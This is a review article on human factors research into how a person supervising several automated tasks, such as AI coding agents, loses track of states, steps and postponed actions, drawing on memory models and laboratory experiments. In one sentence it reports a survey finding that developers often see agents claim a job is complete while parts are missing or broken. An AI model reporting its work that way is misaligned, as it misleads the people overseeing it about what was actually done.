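# Losing track of parallel tasks when supervising automated systems

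## What a supervisor of several automated tasks must keep track of

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automated systems, watches them and steps in when needed, while the systems do the work. Airline pilots work this way for much of a flight, and so do operators of power stations, chemical plants and groups of drones. More recently, software developers have started working this way by giving programming jobs to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human input.

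One person often supervises several automated tasks at once and must remember, for each one, what instructions the machine has, how far it has got, what it needs next and which actions are still outstanding. Mental bookkeeping means keeping that record up to date in memory. It can fail even when every machine works correctly and the person knows the job well. The subject is part of human factors research, the study of how people and equipment work together, and draws heavily on the psychology of memory and attention.

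The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back summaries of the results. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a US National Research Council workshop report, give the term a strict and a broad meaning. Under the strict meaning, the computer senses what is happening, acts, senses the result and adjusts, with only general authorisation from the person. Under the broad meaning, it may only translate commands into detailed actions, or condense data for display, without reacting to what follows. The difference matters for memory because a system that fits the strict meaning can change state while nobody is looking at it.

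Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. A person supervising one machine can follow these steps in order, but a person supervising three may be planning one job, monitoring another and intervening in the third. Switching between tasks before any is finished is called interleaving.

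### From doing a task to following it

A person who does a job by hand learns its state in the process. A person supervising an automated job still needs that knowledge but does not get it this way. In *Ironies of Automation*, an essay on industrial process control that also draws on aviation, Bainbridge (1983) identified two tasks that remain for the operator: monitoring whether the automatic system is working correctly, and taking over or calling someone more experienced when it is not.

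Both depend on what Bainbridge called working storage, the operator's running knowledge of the process. It consists of predictions and decisions the operator has already made and expects to use again, rather than just remembered readings, and it takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over an automated plant in a hurry has had no such period and acts on minimal information. It seems reasonable to extend the argument to several machines, where every switch of attention is a small handover, though Bainbridge was mainly concerned with one process at a time.

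*Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* (Adams and Pew, 1990) describes a similar change when computer screens replaced hundreds of separate gauges. The crew had fewer things to do, but overseeing the automated functions took more discipline and thought. Pilots also faced interleaved demands from different tasks, so one task could become urgent just as information about another arrived. Adams and Pew found little research on how people manage more than two tasks at once, and even less on tasks that require thought.

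Developers who use AI agents similarly report that supervising can be hard even when they have less to do. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% said that agents reduced their workload, yet half of all respondents (101 of 203) both reported a lighter workload and rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. These are opinions about effort, and they do not show how often anyone lost track of a job.

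### Three jobs at half past ten

In an ordinary case, a developer at 10:30 is supervising three AI agents working on an online shop's website. One is running, one is waiting for an answer, and one is due for a check in ten minutes. *ParallelPilot* (2026) calls running several independent sessions at once "parallel AI coding", and the 14 regular users it studied described a double burden of coordinating and monitoring the sessions.

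| | Library upgrade (running) | Search repair (waiting) | Data copy (check at 10:40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Replace an old payment library | Make searches find names with accents | Move customer records to a new database |
| Last command | Change the checkout pages, leave refunds alone | Find the cause and propose a repair | Copy the records in eight batches |
| Present state | Editing the checkout pages | Stopped, asking whether José and Jose count as one name | Third batch under way |
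| Next expected event | A finished draft at about 11:00 | None until the developer replies | A comparison of record counts at 10:40 |
| Postponed action | Warn the finance team before release | Delete some test accounts | Turn the nightly backup on again |

That makes fifteen entries. The goals and last commands stay the same until the developer changes them, but the present states can change at any minute without the developer doing anything. The postponed actions are the easiest to lose, because they exist only in the developer's memory unless the developer has written them down.

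Fifteen items is well above the usual estimates of what a person can hold in immediate memory. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, a review of laboratory psychology for designers, put the limit at about seven, or about three when new items keep replacing old ones, as they do here. But these limits come mostly from tests with unrelated items, and Adams and Pew point out that each part of a familiar situation makes the others easier to remember. A developer who knows the shop's code well therefore does not carry fifteen separate facts. The load is still real, but the count alone doesn't establish when it becomes too much.

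Miyata and Norman (1986), in *Psychological Issues in Support of Multiple Activities*, give terms for the three jobs. A foreground activity is under conscious control, and they assume that a person can have only one at a time. A background activity continues without conscious attention, either because the person does it automatically, as a skilled typist types, or because someone or something else is doing it. A suspended activity has stopped and is waiting to be resumed. At 10:30 the upgrade and the data copy are in the background and the search repair is suspended. Miyata and Norman warn that a person who hands work to a machine may forget having done so if there is no signal when the work ends. They present this as an approximate theory, partly illustrated from their own use of computer terminals, not as an experimental finding.

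The supervisor must also decide when to check the data copy, and remember that schedule. If a quantity fluctuates no faster than W cycles per minute, an observer needs about 2W evenly spaced looks per minute to follow it. If the copying speed rises and falls at most once every twenty minutes, W is 1/20 and 2W is 1/10, so one look every ten minutes is enough. Moray describes a 1966 experiment in which people watched four meters that fluctuated at different speeds. After several hours of practice, they looked at each meter roughly as often as the formula requires, without being aware of it. This is encouraging about practised monitoring, but the formula does not help with the search repair, because a job that stops suddenly to ask a question does not vary smoothly.

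### Five ways the record can fail

A supervisor's belief about a task's state can become outdated. Suppose the library upgrade hits an error at 10:34 and stops. At 10:50 the developer, busy elsewhere, still expects a draft at eleven. The supervisor can also be misled when the machine's own report is wrong. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 41% of developers often encountered agents that claimed completion while parts were missing or broken.

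A supervisor's mistaken belief about one device can go uncorrected for a long time. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a heart operation with five drug-infusion devices in place. When the patient's blood pressure fell, the physicians switched off the device supplying a drug to lower it. The drug kept flowing because switching the device off cut the power but left the fluid path open. The physicians treated the low pressure well and the patient came to no lasting harm, but they did not find the source until the bag was nearly empty. Their belief was false from the start rather than outdated, but the case is relevant because they stopped considering the device once they thought it was off.

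The second failure is losing one's place in a sequence. The 10:40 check has five steps: pause the copying, count the records in the old database, count them in the new one, compare the counts, and resume copying. If the phone rings after the first count, the developer may then skip or repeat a step. Adams and Pew interpret a 1987 airliner crash at Detroit this way. In their account, the crew began a checklist properly, but air traffic control interrupted them before they verified the flaps, the wing surfaces that add lift at low speed. Other matters then distracted them, and they took off with the flaps up.

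A forgotten postponed action can be harder to notice. The developer paused the nightly backup before the copy began and meant to restart it afterwards. The copy finishes and the counts agree, but no screen shows that the backup is still paused, so it doesn't run that night.

A supervisor can also attach information to the wrong task. Suppose the developer has asked a colleague whether the search should treat José and Jose as one name, and also whether the data copy should merge duplicate customer records. The colleague replies, "Yes, treat them as the same," meaning the customer records. The developer remembers the answer correctly but passes it to the search agent. Of the five failures, only this one requires at least two tasks. Miyata and Norman's account of reminders helps explain how it happens. A reminder can signal that something needs attention, describe what it is, or do both. A kitchen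 timer only signals, so the cook must recall which dish it was for. Similarly, a developer who hears an unlabelled chime from one of three agents must work out which task it concerns.

The last problem is a missed event or request. The search agent's question may arrive while the developer is absorbed in the upgrade, leaving the agent idle for an hour. Moray treated the operator as able to take in only one source at a time, so a critical event can occur on any source the operator is not examining. A louder signal helps only partly. Miyata and Norman observed that people deep in a task notice a flash or a tone but take in little or nothing of its meaning.

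These five categories are a convenient way to organize the evidence, not an established taxonomy. They overlap. For example, missing a message that a job has stopped leaves the supervisor with an outdated belief that it is running, and skipping the last step of a check looks much like forgetting a postponed action. A sixth category could cover losing sight of a job's goal.

### How the researchers' terms fit

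"Mental bookkeeping", like the five categories, is not an official term. Woods and colleagues use it for "keeping track of multiple threads of different but interacting sub-problems", and credit a 1991 work by Cook, Woods and McDonald. The second edition, by Woods, Dekker and colleagues (2010), keeps the wording. Their threads interact within one incident, whereas the developer's three jobs may be unrelated except that they all need the same person's attention.

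Researchers have technical terms for parts of the record. Prospective memory means remembering to carry out an intended action at the right moment, and it covers both the paused backup and the 10:40 check. Placekeeping means keeping track of which steps of a sequence have been done and which comes next. Mode awareness, a narrower term, means knowing which setting the automation is in and anticipating what it will do next. It has its own literature, mostly about pilots.

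Situation awareness, the broadest of these terms, means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Researchers have disagreed over whether it names a process or the knowledge that results. Adams and Pew separate the two and reserve the term for what a pilot actually has in mind, as opposed to what the pilot ought to have known. Because the term is so broad, "the operator lost situation awareness" could describe any of the five failures and does little to identify which part of the record went wrong. None of these terms specifically covers the answer that went to the wrong agent.

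### Other reasons for the same mistake

Suppose the developer has not checked the data copy by 10:40. The developer may have forgotten, may have lost focus while watching the copy, may not know how to compare the counts, or may have remembered the check but skipped it because the agent had not failed so far.

Bainbridge discussed all three of these alternatives, and each can occur with a single machine. For boredom, Bainbridge cited laboratory studies that found even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators who only watch lose their fine control skills, and rarely used knowledge becomes harder to retrieve. Operators also come to trust equipment that has worked acceptably for a long period, and then do not monitor it effectively. Sheridan and Hennessy add that the operator's behaviour depends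 on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is.

A rough way to separate these causes is to imagine that the developer had an accurate, up-to-date table at 10:40. If the mistake would disappear, it was probably a failure of bookkeeping. The table would not help a developer who cannot compare the counts, and one who trusts the agent too much would read the entry and ignore it. Boredom is harder to rule out, since a fresh reminder might rouse a bored person as well as a forgetful one. Making people keep the table themselves would not rule it out either. Plants have long required operators to write logs to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

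The causes also reinforce one another. A developer who trusts an agent checks it less often, so the developer's beliefs about it rest on older information. An observer therefore cannot tell which cause led to a missed check without some evidence of what the developer was thinking at the time.

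## How memory theory explains the loss of a suspended task

The developer took a phone call after the first count of the 10:40 check. When the call ended three minutes later, the developer had to work out which step came next. *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) treats this as ordinary recall, subject to the same forgetting as memory for any fact or event. The paper defines a "goal" as a mental representation of an intention, such as "count the new database" or "turn the backup on again".

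Most earlier computer models of problem solving stored goals in a stack, which works like a pile of plates. Starting a subtask puts a new goal on top, and finishing it removes that goal, leaving the old one intact underneath. Someone with such a memory would never lose a suspended task. Altmann and Trafton argued that researchers had adopted the stack for convenience, so they could study how people solve problems without also modelling memory, and that psychologists later came to treat it as a discovery about the mind.

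### Activation, decay and interference

In Altmann and Trafton's model, every goal has a level of activation, and the goal that comes to mind is the one with the highest activation at that moment. If nothing in the surroundings is bringing a goal to mind, its activation depends only on its history:

m = ln(n / √T)

Here m is the goal's activation, n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal, and T is the goal's age in seconds. Each retrieval raises the activation, and time lowers it.

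A goal that the developer has retrieved 4 times in 16 seconds has an activation of m = ln(4/4) = 0. If the developer does not think of it again, its activation at 64 seconds is m = ln(4/8) = −0.69. By then the developer has a new goal from the phone call. If the developer has retrieved the new goal 4 times in the last 16 seconds, its activation is 0, so it comes to mind ahead of the older one. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest competitor the interference level. A suspended goal's activation has to rise above that level before the goal is likely to direct behaviour again.

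A goal's activation falls by 0.69 each time its age quadruples, so it loses as much between 16 and 64 seconds as between 16 and 64 minutes.

The formula simplifies an equation from ACT-R, a general theory of cognition that researchers run as a computer program. In the full equation, each retrieval adds to the goal's activation by an amount that shrinks with time. The simplified formula assumes that the retrievals are evenly spaced over the goal's life, but in the example they all fall in the first quarter. With one retrieval every four seconds at the start and none afterwards, the full equation gives a fall of 0.97 instead of 0.69, so the older goal is still less active than the newer one, and by a wider margin.

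Activation also fluctuates randomly from moment to moment. With the amount of noise that Altmann and Trafton assume, and only these two goals in memory, the older one would still be the more active about one time in six. So the developer would sometimes resume the check correctly without any help, and would sometimes drift back to an old task in the middle of a new one. (The model also has a threshold below which a person cannot retrieve a goal unaided. The one-in-six figure ignores it.)

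A new goal also takes effort to establish. In the model, a person retrieves it about ten times a second until it stands out from the old ones. If the person stops too early, the goal fades before they have finished with it, but if they go on too long, it becomes strong enough to interfere with later goals. Altmann and Trafton calculated the best balance for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A new goal came up roughly every seven seconds, and at that pace the model did best with one to two seconds of strengthening per goal. People in an existing data set spent about 2.4 seconds per goal on the moves that needed planning, but that time also had to cover working out the next goal. If the same limits apply to supervision, a developer who answers three agents in quick succession may spend too little time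 on each new goal to remember it.

### What a cue adds

People recall a suspended goal mainly through priming, in which seeing or thinking of something associated with the goal raises its activation. If a cue adds 1.0, the activation of the goal in the example rises from −0.69 to 0.31, above that of the phone call. Without a cue, it could exceed the phone call's activation only through a chance fluctuation.

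In the model, the association between cue and goal forms when the person has both in mind together, and this has to happen before the switch. If the developer looks at the first count on the screen while the phone is still ringing and thinks "new database next", the same line can bring the goal back after the call. A line that the developer never noticed before the call cannot do this, although the developer could still read it and work out the next step. A cue also works better when few other goals share it, so a plain text window that looks the same for all three agents is a poor cue for any of them.

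Altmann and Trafton use the term "interruption lag" for the time between an alert and the interruption, and they predicted that people could use it to prepare. *Toward a Unified Theory of the Multitasking Continuum* (Salvucci, Taatgen and Borst, 2009) describes an experiment that supports this prediction, in which people with eight seconds' warning resumed their task faster than people with none. The advantage shrank with practice. By the third 20-minute session, the resumption lag (the time from returning to the task to the first action on it) was about 3.7 seconds with a warning and 4.3 seconds without.

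### Remembering to act at the right moment

The paused backup is a different kind of problem, because the developer has not been interrupted in the middle of it. Restarting it depends on prospective memory. In *Prospective Memory, Concurrent Task Management, and Pilot Error*, Dismukes and Nowinski distinguish this from ordinary recall by the lack of an explicit prompt when the time comes. People who forget can usually say what they meant to do when asked, but they did not remember it at the right moment.

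Researchers disagree about how people normally remember a deferred intention. On what Dismukes and Nowinski call the automatic view, the intention returns when the person notices something associated with it, as when a kitchen timer reminds someone of the cookies in the oven. On the strategic view, people have to monitor for the right moment, which takes attention away from whatever else they are doing. A compromise published in 2000 holds that people do either, depending on the task. Dismukes and Nowinski favour the automatic view, with monitoring as an occasional supplement, and explain it with the same ideas of activation and association that Altmann and Trafton use. They add that the current task has an advantage because it directs people's attention to the things it needs, and those things remind them of more of the same task.

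On this account, it matters a great deal whether an intention depends on an event or a time. "Turn the backup on when the counts agree" depends on an event the developer will be looking at, so the matching totals can act as the cue. "Check the copy at 10:40" is harder to remember because the screen at 10:40 looks much as it did at 10:39, and nothing in the work prompts the developer to look at the clock. People do have some sense of elapsed time. When Salvucci and colleagues wrote their paper, a recent extension of ACT-R represented this sense as an internal clock, but it covers only intervals from several seconds to several minutes.

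An intention that depends on something not happening should be even harder to remember. "Look into the upgrade if no draft has arrived by eleven" requires the developer to remember the deadline and also to notice that a message is missing, which is hard because a missing message provides no cue. This ordering of difficulty is an inference from the cue account, and it applies only where there is no alarm, since an alarm at 10:40 turns the time into an event that can act as a cue.

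Even with an event as a cue, restarting the backup is easy to forget because it comes after the main purpose of the job is complete, like collecting the original after making photocopies. In a 1997 model by Byrne and Bovair, which Altmann and Trafton adapt, the main goal supports memory for such a step only while that goal is active. That support fades once the counts agree. Altmann and Trafton conclude that people forget these steps by default, and that they usually remember them because practice has turned the preceding step into a cue. A developer who moves a database once a year has had little chance to learn that association.

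One defence is to keep the intention in mind the whole time, but the strategic view predicts that the current task will then always suffer to some degree. Dismukes and Nowinski doubt that people can monitor for long in real work, particularly since they usually have several intentions stored at once. There is some evidence that rehearsal, a related activity, impairs the current task. In a driving-simulator experiment that Salvucci and colleagues describe, people steered and braked slightly worse while rehearsing a list of numbers than while only driving.

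### When two tasks need the same resource

Rehearsing and driving interfere because they use some of the same mental resources. Salvucci and Taatgen (2008) proposed a general account of such conflicts in *Threaded Cognition*. Each task runs as a thread, which is all the processing that serves one goal. Threads share resources, including vision, hearing, the hands, memory for facts and a central resource that selects the next step. Different resources can work in parallel, but each handles only one request at a time.

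Salvucci and Taatgen compare multitasking to a cook filling several orders. The fish can bake while the pasta boils, but the cake has to wait for the oven, and when two dishes need the cook at once, one has to wait. In their theory, each task is a thread that takes a free resource when it needs one and releases it after using the result. When several threads are waiting for the central resource, the one that has gone longest without it goes next. No separate manager in the mind schedules the tasks. The number of tasks therefore matters less than whether they need the same resource at the same time.

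The most important resource for bookkeeping is a small store for intermediate information, such as the developer's first count while they are making the second. Researchers call its contents the problem state, and the theory holds that the store has room for only one item. Taatgen's *When does doing two things at once work?* gives the example of doing mental arithmetic while remembering a route. Neither task uses the eyes or hands, but they slow each other down because both use this store.

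Borst, Buwalda and colleagues (2013), in *Avoiding the problem state bottleneck by strategic use of the environment*, measured the effect using data from 24 students who switched after every response between solving a ten-column subtraction problem and typing a ten-letter string. In the easy versions, the students had nothing to remember between responses. In the hard versions, they had to remember whether to carry a one in the subtraction, and which word they were typing and their place in it. When both tasks were hard, subtraction responses took 483 milliseconds longer than expected from adding the separate effects of each task's difficulty. A small mark on the screen showing whether to carry cut this extra delay to 248 milliseconds.

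Borst and colleagues concluded that people use such a mark only when it is faster than relying on memory, even if memory is less accurate. This matters to designers because a supervisor may ignore a correct display if an unreliable memory comes to mind sooner.

Salvucci and colleagues reconcile threaded cognition with memory for goals by separating two meanings of "goal". In threaded cognition, a goal is the control state, which determines what task the person is doing. Such goals stay active side by side and do not decay. In memory for goals, a goal is the working information that the task needs. When a second task takes over the one-item store, the first task's working information moves into long-term memory and starts to decay. Retrieving it takes time and may fail. After the phone call, the developer may therefore remember that there is a check to finish but not whether the first count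 is done.

Salvucci and colleagues simulated a five-second interruption to see how much rehearsal helps. With nothing else to do, the simulated person rehearsed the working information 24 times and then retrieved it in 47 milliseconds. Retrieval took 326 milliseconds after five rehearsals and 707 after two. In another simulation, with no warning and no rehearsal, retrieval failed and the simulated person had to work out the state of the task again from the screen.

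### Predictions for the five failures

All three accounts can be extended to the five bookkeeping failures, although none was written for this purpose and some of the entries below are inferences.

| Failure | Memory for goals | Prospective memory | Threaded cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated belief | A well-rehearsed old state outweighs a newer one | Nothing prompts a fresh look | Another task is using the eyes |
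| Lost place | An earlier or neighbouring step is more active than the right one | The intention to go back has no cue | The interrupting task has taken over the one-item store |
| Forgotten postponed action | Activation has decayed and nothing primes the goal | No cue appears, or the person does not notice it, while there is time to act | Other tasks leave little capacity for rehearsal |
| Information given to the wrong task | An ambiguous message primes two goals, and the more active one prevails | A cue has less effect when several intentions share it | The store holds details of the other task |
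| Missed event | No direct prediction | Absorbing work keeps the person from processing the cue | The message has to wait for a busy resource |

ACT-R applies the activation formula to memories in general, whether or not they are still true. If the developer has thought "the upgrade is running" ten times in 400 seconds, that belief has an activation of ln(10/20) = −0.69. The memory of a message that the upgrade has stopped, noticed once nine seconds ago, has an activation of ln(1/3) = −1.10, so the old belief is still stronger. Rehearsing the state of a machine may therefore make a later correction less likely to come to mind, unless the developer stops to take it in.

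The theories differ over which interruptions are most likely to make people lose their place in a task. Decay theory predicts that long interruptions should do the most damage. The one-item store theory predicts that the worst interruptions should be those that require the person to hold information, so a short call about sales figures could be worse than a longer wait with nothing to remember. Hodgetts and Jones found evidence for both influences when they interrupted people working on the Tower of London, a puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi. People took longer to retrieve the old goal after a longer suspension and after a more complex interruption.

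Threaded cognition explains a late response better than a missed one. In this theory, a request for a busy resource waits until the resource is free. The search agent's question stays on the screen, so the theory alone predicts that the developer will answer it a little late. To explain an hour's delay, we must also assume that the developer never looked at that part of the screen, or looked and then forgot the question.

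### Objections and replies

A common worry about models like these is that researchers can adjust enough numbers to fit almost any result. This worry partly applies to Altmann and Trafton's model. They took the decay rate from ACT-R's standard settings and the noise level from an earlier simulation of a different task, but they estimated from the data how strict a test a new goal must pass before strengthening stops. They also tried the model on only one data set, and they called the model "undoubtedly incomplete".

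Salvucci and Taatgen estimated no new parameters for their simplest pairs of tasks, and four for driving combined with a simple choice task. They then reused the driving model, without further estimates, to predict how much more slowly drivers would brake when they also had to judge sentences and remember words from them. The model predicted a delay of 0.54 seconds, and the measured delay was 0.56 seconds. This is an impressive match, but without the extra task the simulated drivers braked in 1.00 seconds and the real ones in about 1.6. Salvucci and Taatgen had no explanation for this difference.

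Rehearsal also makes the theories difficult to refute, because researchers can add it to a model wherever the data require. Salvucci and colleagues matched the results of the warning experiment with two versions of their model. The version with rehearsal only during the warning resembled people early in practice, and the version with rehearsal during the interruption as well resembled them later on. There is sometimes separate evidence of rehearsal, however, as some participants in that experiment could be heard rehearsing while they worked on the interrupting task.

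Some psychologists reject the theory's starting assumption that intentions have no special status in memory. They cite experiments in which people remembered a script they were about to act out better than one they would only watch. Altmann and Trafton reply that the participants had two seconds to rehearse the script they would perform. They predict that the advantage will shrink if experimenters remove that opportunity.

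The theory's most serious limitation for supervision is the time scale. In the Tower of Hanoi data, a goal might wait five to ten seconds before the person needed it again, whereas the developer's paused backup waits for the entire data copy. Salvucci and Taatgen exclude switching between long projects over minutes or hours. Salvucci and colleagues extend the theory to longer intervals but acknowledge that it "currently says little" about planning and scheduling over longer periods. Prospective memory research has a similar gap. Dismukes and Nowinski identified five kinds of situation in which pilots must remember to act, including interrupted and interleaved tasks, but most laboratory work has covered only one, the single postponed action.

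Researchers have begun to apply the model to a wider range of tasks, though not to longer intervals. Trafton and Harrison (2023), in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, fitted a version of the model to data from a classic laboratory procedure of 1990. In the usual form of that procedure, people work on a task such as rating words and must press a key when a particular word appears.

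A more recent experiment, *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, tested the memory explanation more directly. Interruptions affected how often people made errors in the sequence of steps, but not how often they made other errors. This suggests a problem with memory for the task rather than a general loss of attention, which would probably have increased both. The evidence for decay was weaker. Longer interruptions produced only a non-significant trend towards greater disruption, but the researchers had chosen a sample size suited to detecting large effects, so they could not rule out a smaller effect.

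## Laboratory experiments on keeping track and losing one's place

Experiments suggest that a person supervising delivery drones would find it harder to keep track of the battery levels of six drones than to keep track of six changing values for one drone, such as its battery level, height and speed.

Yntema and Mueser introduced the standard test in 1960. The experimenter presents a series of new values for the attributes of one or more objects, and occasionally stops to ask for the latest value of one attribute. *Memory for Continually Changing Information* (Schoppek, 2000) describes the original comparison, in which people followed either many attributes of one object or one attribute of many objects. They remembered less with many objects. The usual explanation is interference. A battery level of 60% could belong to any of six drones, but people don't confuse a height in metres with a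 battery level.

### Which values people confuse

The 1960 comparison changed two things at once: the number of objects, and whether the values were all of the same kind. Venturino varied them separately in a 1997 experiment published in the journal *Human Factors*. A hundred people followed information about fire engines, each under one of four conditions. With four values to remember, the conditions looked like this:

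| | Same attribute | Different attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Several engines | The number of firefighters on each of four engines | The number of firefighters on one engine, the location of another, and so on |
| One engine | The last four numbers of firefighters on that engine | Four different facts about that engine |

A new value appeared every seven seconds. After every five to seven updates, the experimenter asked for one current value. Each block of 75 to 105 updates contained 15 such questions. Everyone did the task with two, four and six values.

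Whether the values were of the same kind accounted for 15% of the variation in accuracy, and the number of engines for only 1%. Having more values to remember reduced accuracy much more when they were all of the same kind. Schoppek doubted that the 1% reflected a real effect, because people who followed one attribute of one engine had to remember past values, which is a different task from remembering several current ones.

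In 44% of the errors, people gave the value that had been correct before the latest update. Each attribute had six possible values, so someone guessing at random among the five wrong ones would pick the previous value about 20% of the time. People gave these outdated answers in 4.58 seconds on average, compared with 5.30 for other wrong answers. This fits ACT-R's prediction that an old belief can come to mind ahead of a newer one. The comparison is only with other errors, so it doesn't show that people were as quick to give an outdated answer as a correct one.

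Venturino suggested that people might have a separate memory capacity for changing information. Schoppek replied that ordinary forgetting and interference were enough to explain the results, and built a model to show it. If a person follows n values and each update replaces one of them at random, the i-th most recent update is still current with probability (1 − 1/n)^(i−1). With four values, the third most recent update has a 0.75² ≈ 0.56 chance of still being correct. The model multiplies this probability by the chance that the person can recall the update, which falls as the update gets older.

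If the values are all of the same kind, the model also multiplies the chance of recall by 1/n + 0.5, which is 1 for two values, 0.75 for four and 0.67 for six. Under this model, a supervisor following one attribute of six identical machines is a third less likely to recall a given value than someone following six values of different kinds. After Schoppek adjusted the 0.5 and the number of times a person rehearses each update to fit the data, the model accounted for 89% of the variation among the twelve average scores.

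In the model, only current values compete with each other, which does not easily explain why people gave so many outdated answers. Adding random noise to memory would let old values intrude, but Schoppek expected that to produce more interference than people showed, and left the question open. Schoppek also proposed testing the model's practical implication that people should rehearse only the newest value, because rehearsing older ones strengthens them and makes it harder for later updates to compete.

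A fixed place on the screen can remove the interference. Schoppek cites a 1999 experiment by Hess, Detweiler and Ellis in which the usual disadvantage of following one attribute of many objects disappeared when each position on the display had a constant relation to the values. This is a reason to give each machine a permanent position when one person supervises several identical machines. A list that moves the most recently active machine to the top keeps changing those positions.

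The developer's three agents are easy to tell apart by their goals, but the same few words (running, waiting, finished) describe all their states. By this reasoning, the developer is more likely to mix up the states than the goals, and the states, unlike the goals, change without warning. If the developer were supervising thirty similar library upgrades instead of three different jobs, the goals would be easy to confuse too.

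The fire-engine values were arbitrary, though, and real ones seldom are. A supervisor who knows that one drone has the longest route can expect it to have the lowest battery. Adams and Pew argue that the parts of a familiar situation support one another in memory, which suggests that interference would be weaker in familiar situations. The experimenter also presented every change directly to the participant, so the experiment did not test whether people notice that a machine has changed state.

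### Losing one's place among seven steps

People rarely make mistakes in familiar sequences, which makes them hard to study. In one earlier experiment, each participant had to make 50 cups of coffee before there were enough mistakes to analyse. For *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick therefore designed a task in which the order is easy to know but hard to keep track of.

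The steps follow the letters of the word UNRAVEL. Each screen shows a letter and a digit, and each step requires a choice about one feature of them. At U, the person decides whether a character is underlined or italic, at N whether the letter is near the start of the alphabet or far from it, and at R whether a character is red or yellow. At L, the person decides whether the digit is less or more than five, then starts again at U. All seven choices are possible on every screen, so the screen doesn't show which step comes next.

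Each possible answer has its own key, so the researchers could tell from a single key press which step the person thought was due. Pressing the key for "red" when the N step is due is a sequence error. Pressing "red" at the R step when the character is yellow is a different kind of error, because the person is at the right step but has chosen the wrong answer.

After every six steps on average, and without warning, the screen changed and the person had to copy a few characters before carrying on from the same place. The 300 students who took part made these sequence errors:

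| Interruption | Average length | Errors on the first step afterwards | Errors on later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying four characters (200 students) | 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Copying two letters (100 students) | 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

Errors of the other kind did not increase after either interruption, which is the same pattern that *Opportune moments for task interruptions* found.

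The longer interruption tripled the error rate, but its effect on a whole procedure is smaller. If errors at different steps are independent, a run of seven uninterrupted steps has about a 12% chance of containing at least one sequence error, and one four-character interruption raises that to about 16%. The increase matters most where interruptions are frequent or a single wrong step can do serious harm.

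Decay alone cannot explain the result, because the shorter interruption lasted only about as long as one step of the main task. Altmann and colleagues suggest that while a person attends to the current step, activation spreads from it to the next one. An interruption stops this spread by drawing attention away, while other steps stay active from recent use, so the next step is less likely to be selected over them.

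Correct responses were about 0.3 seconds slower after the longer interruption and no slower after the shorter one. People mostly continued without stopping to work out where they were. A supervisor who has lost their place after a brief distraction may therefore not feel any hesitation that would alert them to it.

It made no difference whether the four characters were digits or letters that doubled as answers in the main task. The characters stayed on the screen while the person typed, so copying them required little memory. Under the one-item store theory, such interruptions should do little harm, yet they still caused errors. This suggests that an interruption can be disruptive without being mentally demanding, but it does not refute the theory, because even copying needs some storage.

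After an interruption, people were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one, though in the two-letter experiment the difference was too small to be reliable. In uninterrupted work, skipping a step was more common. The consequences depend on the procedure. Repeating a record count takes the developer an extra minute, but copying the same batch of customer records twice could create duplicates.

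Altmann and Trafton (2015), in *Brief Lags in Interrupted Sequential Performance*, gave 150 people the same task and blanked the screen for one second between some of the steps. People kept their place better after these pauses. In the model that Altmann and Trafton propose, a person finds the next step by remembering the last one and looking up what follows it, and a pause makes the last step easier to distinguish from earlier ones. The harm in the 2014 experiments therefore probably came at least partly from having something else to do, rather than from the delay. Most participants reported rehearsing their place during interruptions, as assumed in the memory-for-goals model.

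The effect of interruptions on errors may depend on the length of the sequence. In *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*, the tasks had only three or four steps, and interruptions made people slower but not less accurate. The researchers thought a shorter sequence might make it easier to keep one's place. The developer's 10:40 check has five steps, between the lengths used in the two designs.

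The display probably matters as well. Altmann and colleagues noted that earlier interruption studies had usually found delays but no increase in errors, and suggested that richer displays had given people the information to reconstruct where they were. If the first record count is still on the developer's screen after the phone call, the developer will probably lose only the time it takes to read it, provided they look before carrying on.

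### Postponed actions in simulated air traffic control

Air traffic controllers often have to delay an instruction for a few minutes while they deal with something else. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, and his colleagues have studied this with a simulator that students can learn in an hour or two. The student accepts each aircraft as it enters an area of airspace on the screen, hands it off to the next controller as it leaves, and changes the altitude of any aircraft that would otherwise pass too close to another.

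In *Remembering to execute deferred tasks in simulated air traffic control* (Wilson, Farrell and colleagues, 2018), students had to remember to come back later and resolve a particular conflict between aircraft, and to hand off a particular aircraft later in an unusual way. Sometimes the screen went blank in the meantime, and sometimes it switched to a different area of airspace that the student had to manage for 27 seconds.

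Even a blank screen made students slower to return to the conflict. Managing the second area slowed them no more than the blank screen did, but it made them more likely to forget the conflict altogether. Wilson and colleagues concluded that work similar to the interrupted task is especially likely to cause forgetting through interference. Neither interruption affected the unusual handoff.

*Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control* (Wilson, Strickland and colleagues, 2019) reports a follow-up experiment that examined the handoff more closely. The analysis covered 70 students, who each did 32 five-minute trials. In every trial, a message told the student to hand off one aircraft with an arrow key instead of the usual H key. The aircraft flashed for handoff after a delay of 37, 77 or 117 seconds. In half the trials, a second area of airspace replaced the first for 27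 seconds of the delay.

Students pressed H by mistake more often after longer delays. The interruption again made no difference, even when the aircraft flashed as soon as the interruption ended. Wilson and colleagues suggested that the display reminded students of their intention, and that the flash was a more reliable cue than anything in the conflict task. This agrees with the idea that an intention tied to a visible event is easier to remember. But every departing aircraft flashed the same way, so students could not have known from the flash alone which aircraft was the exception.

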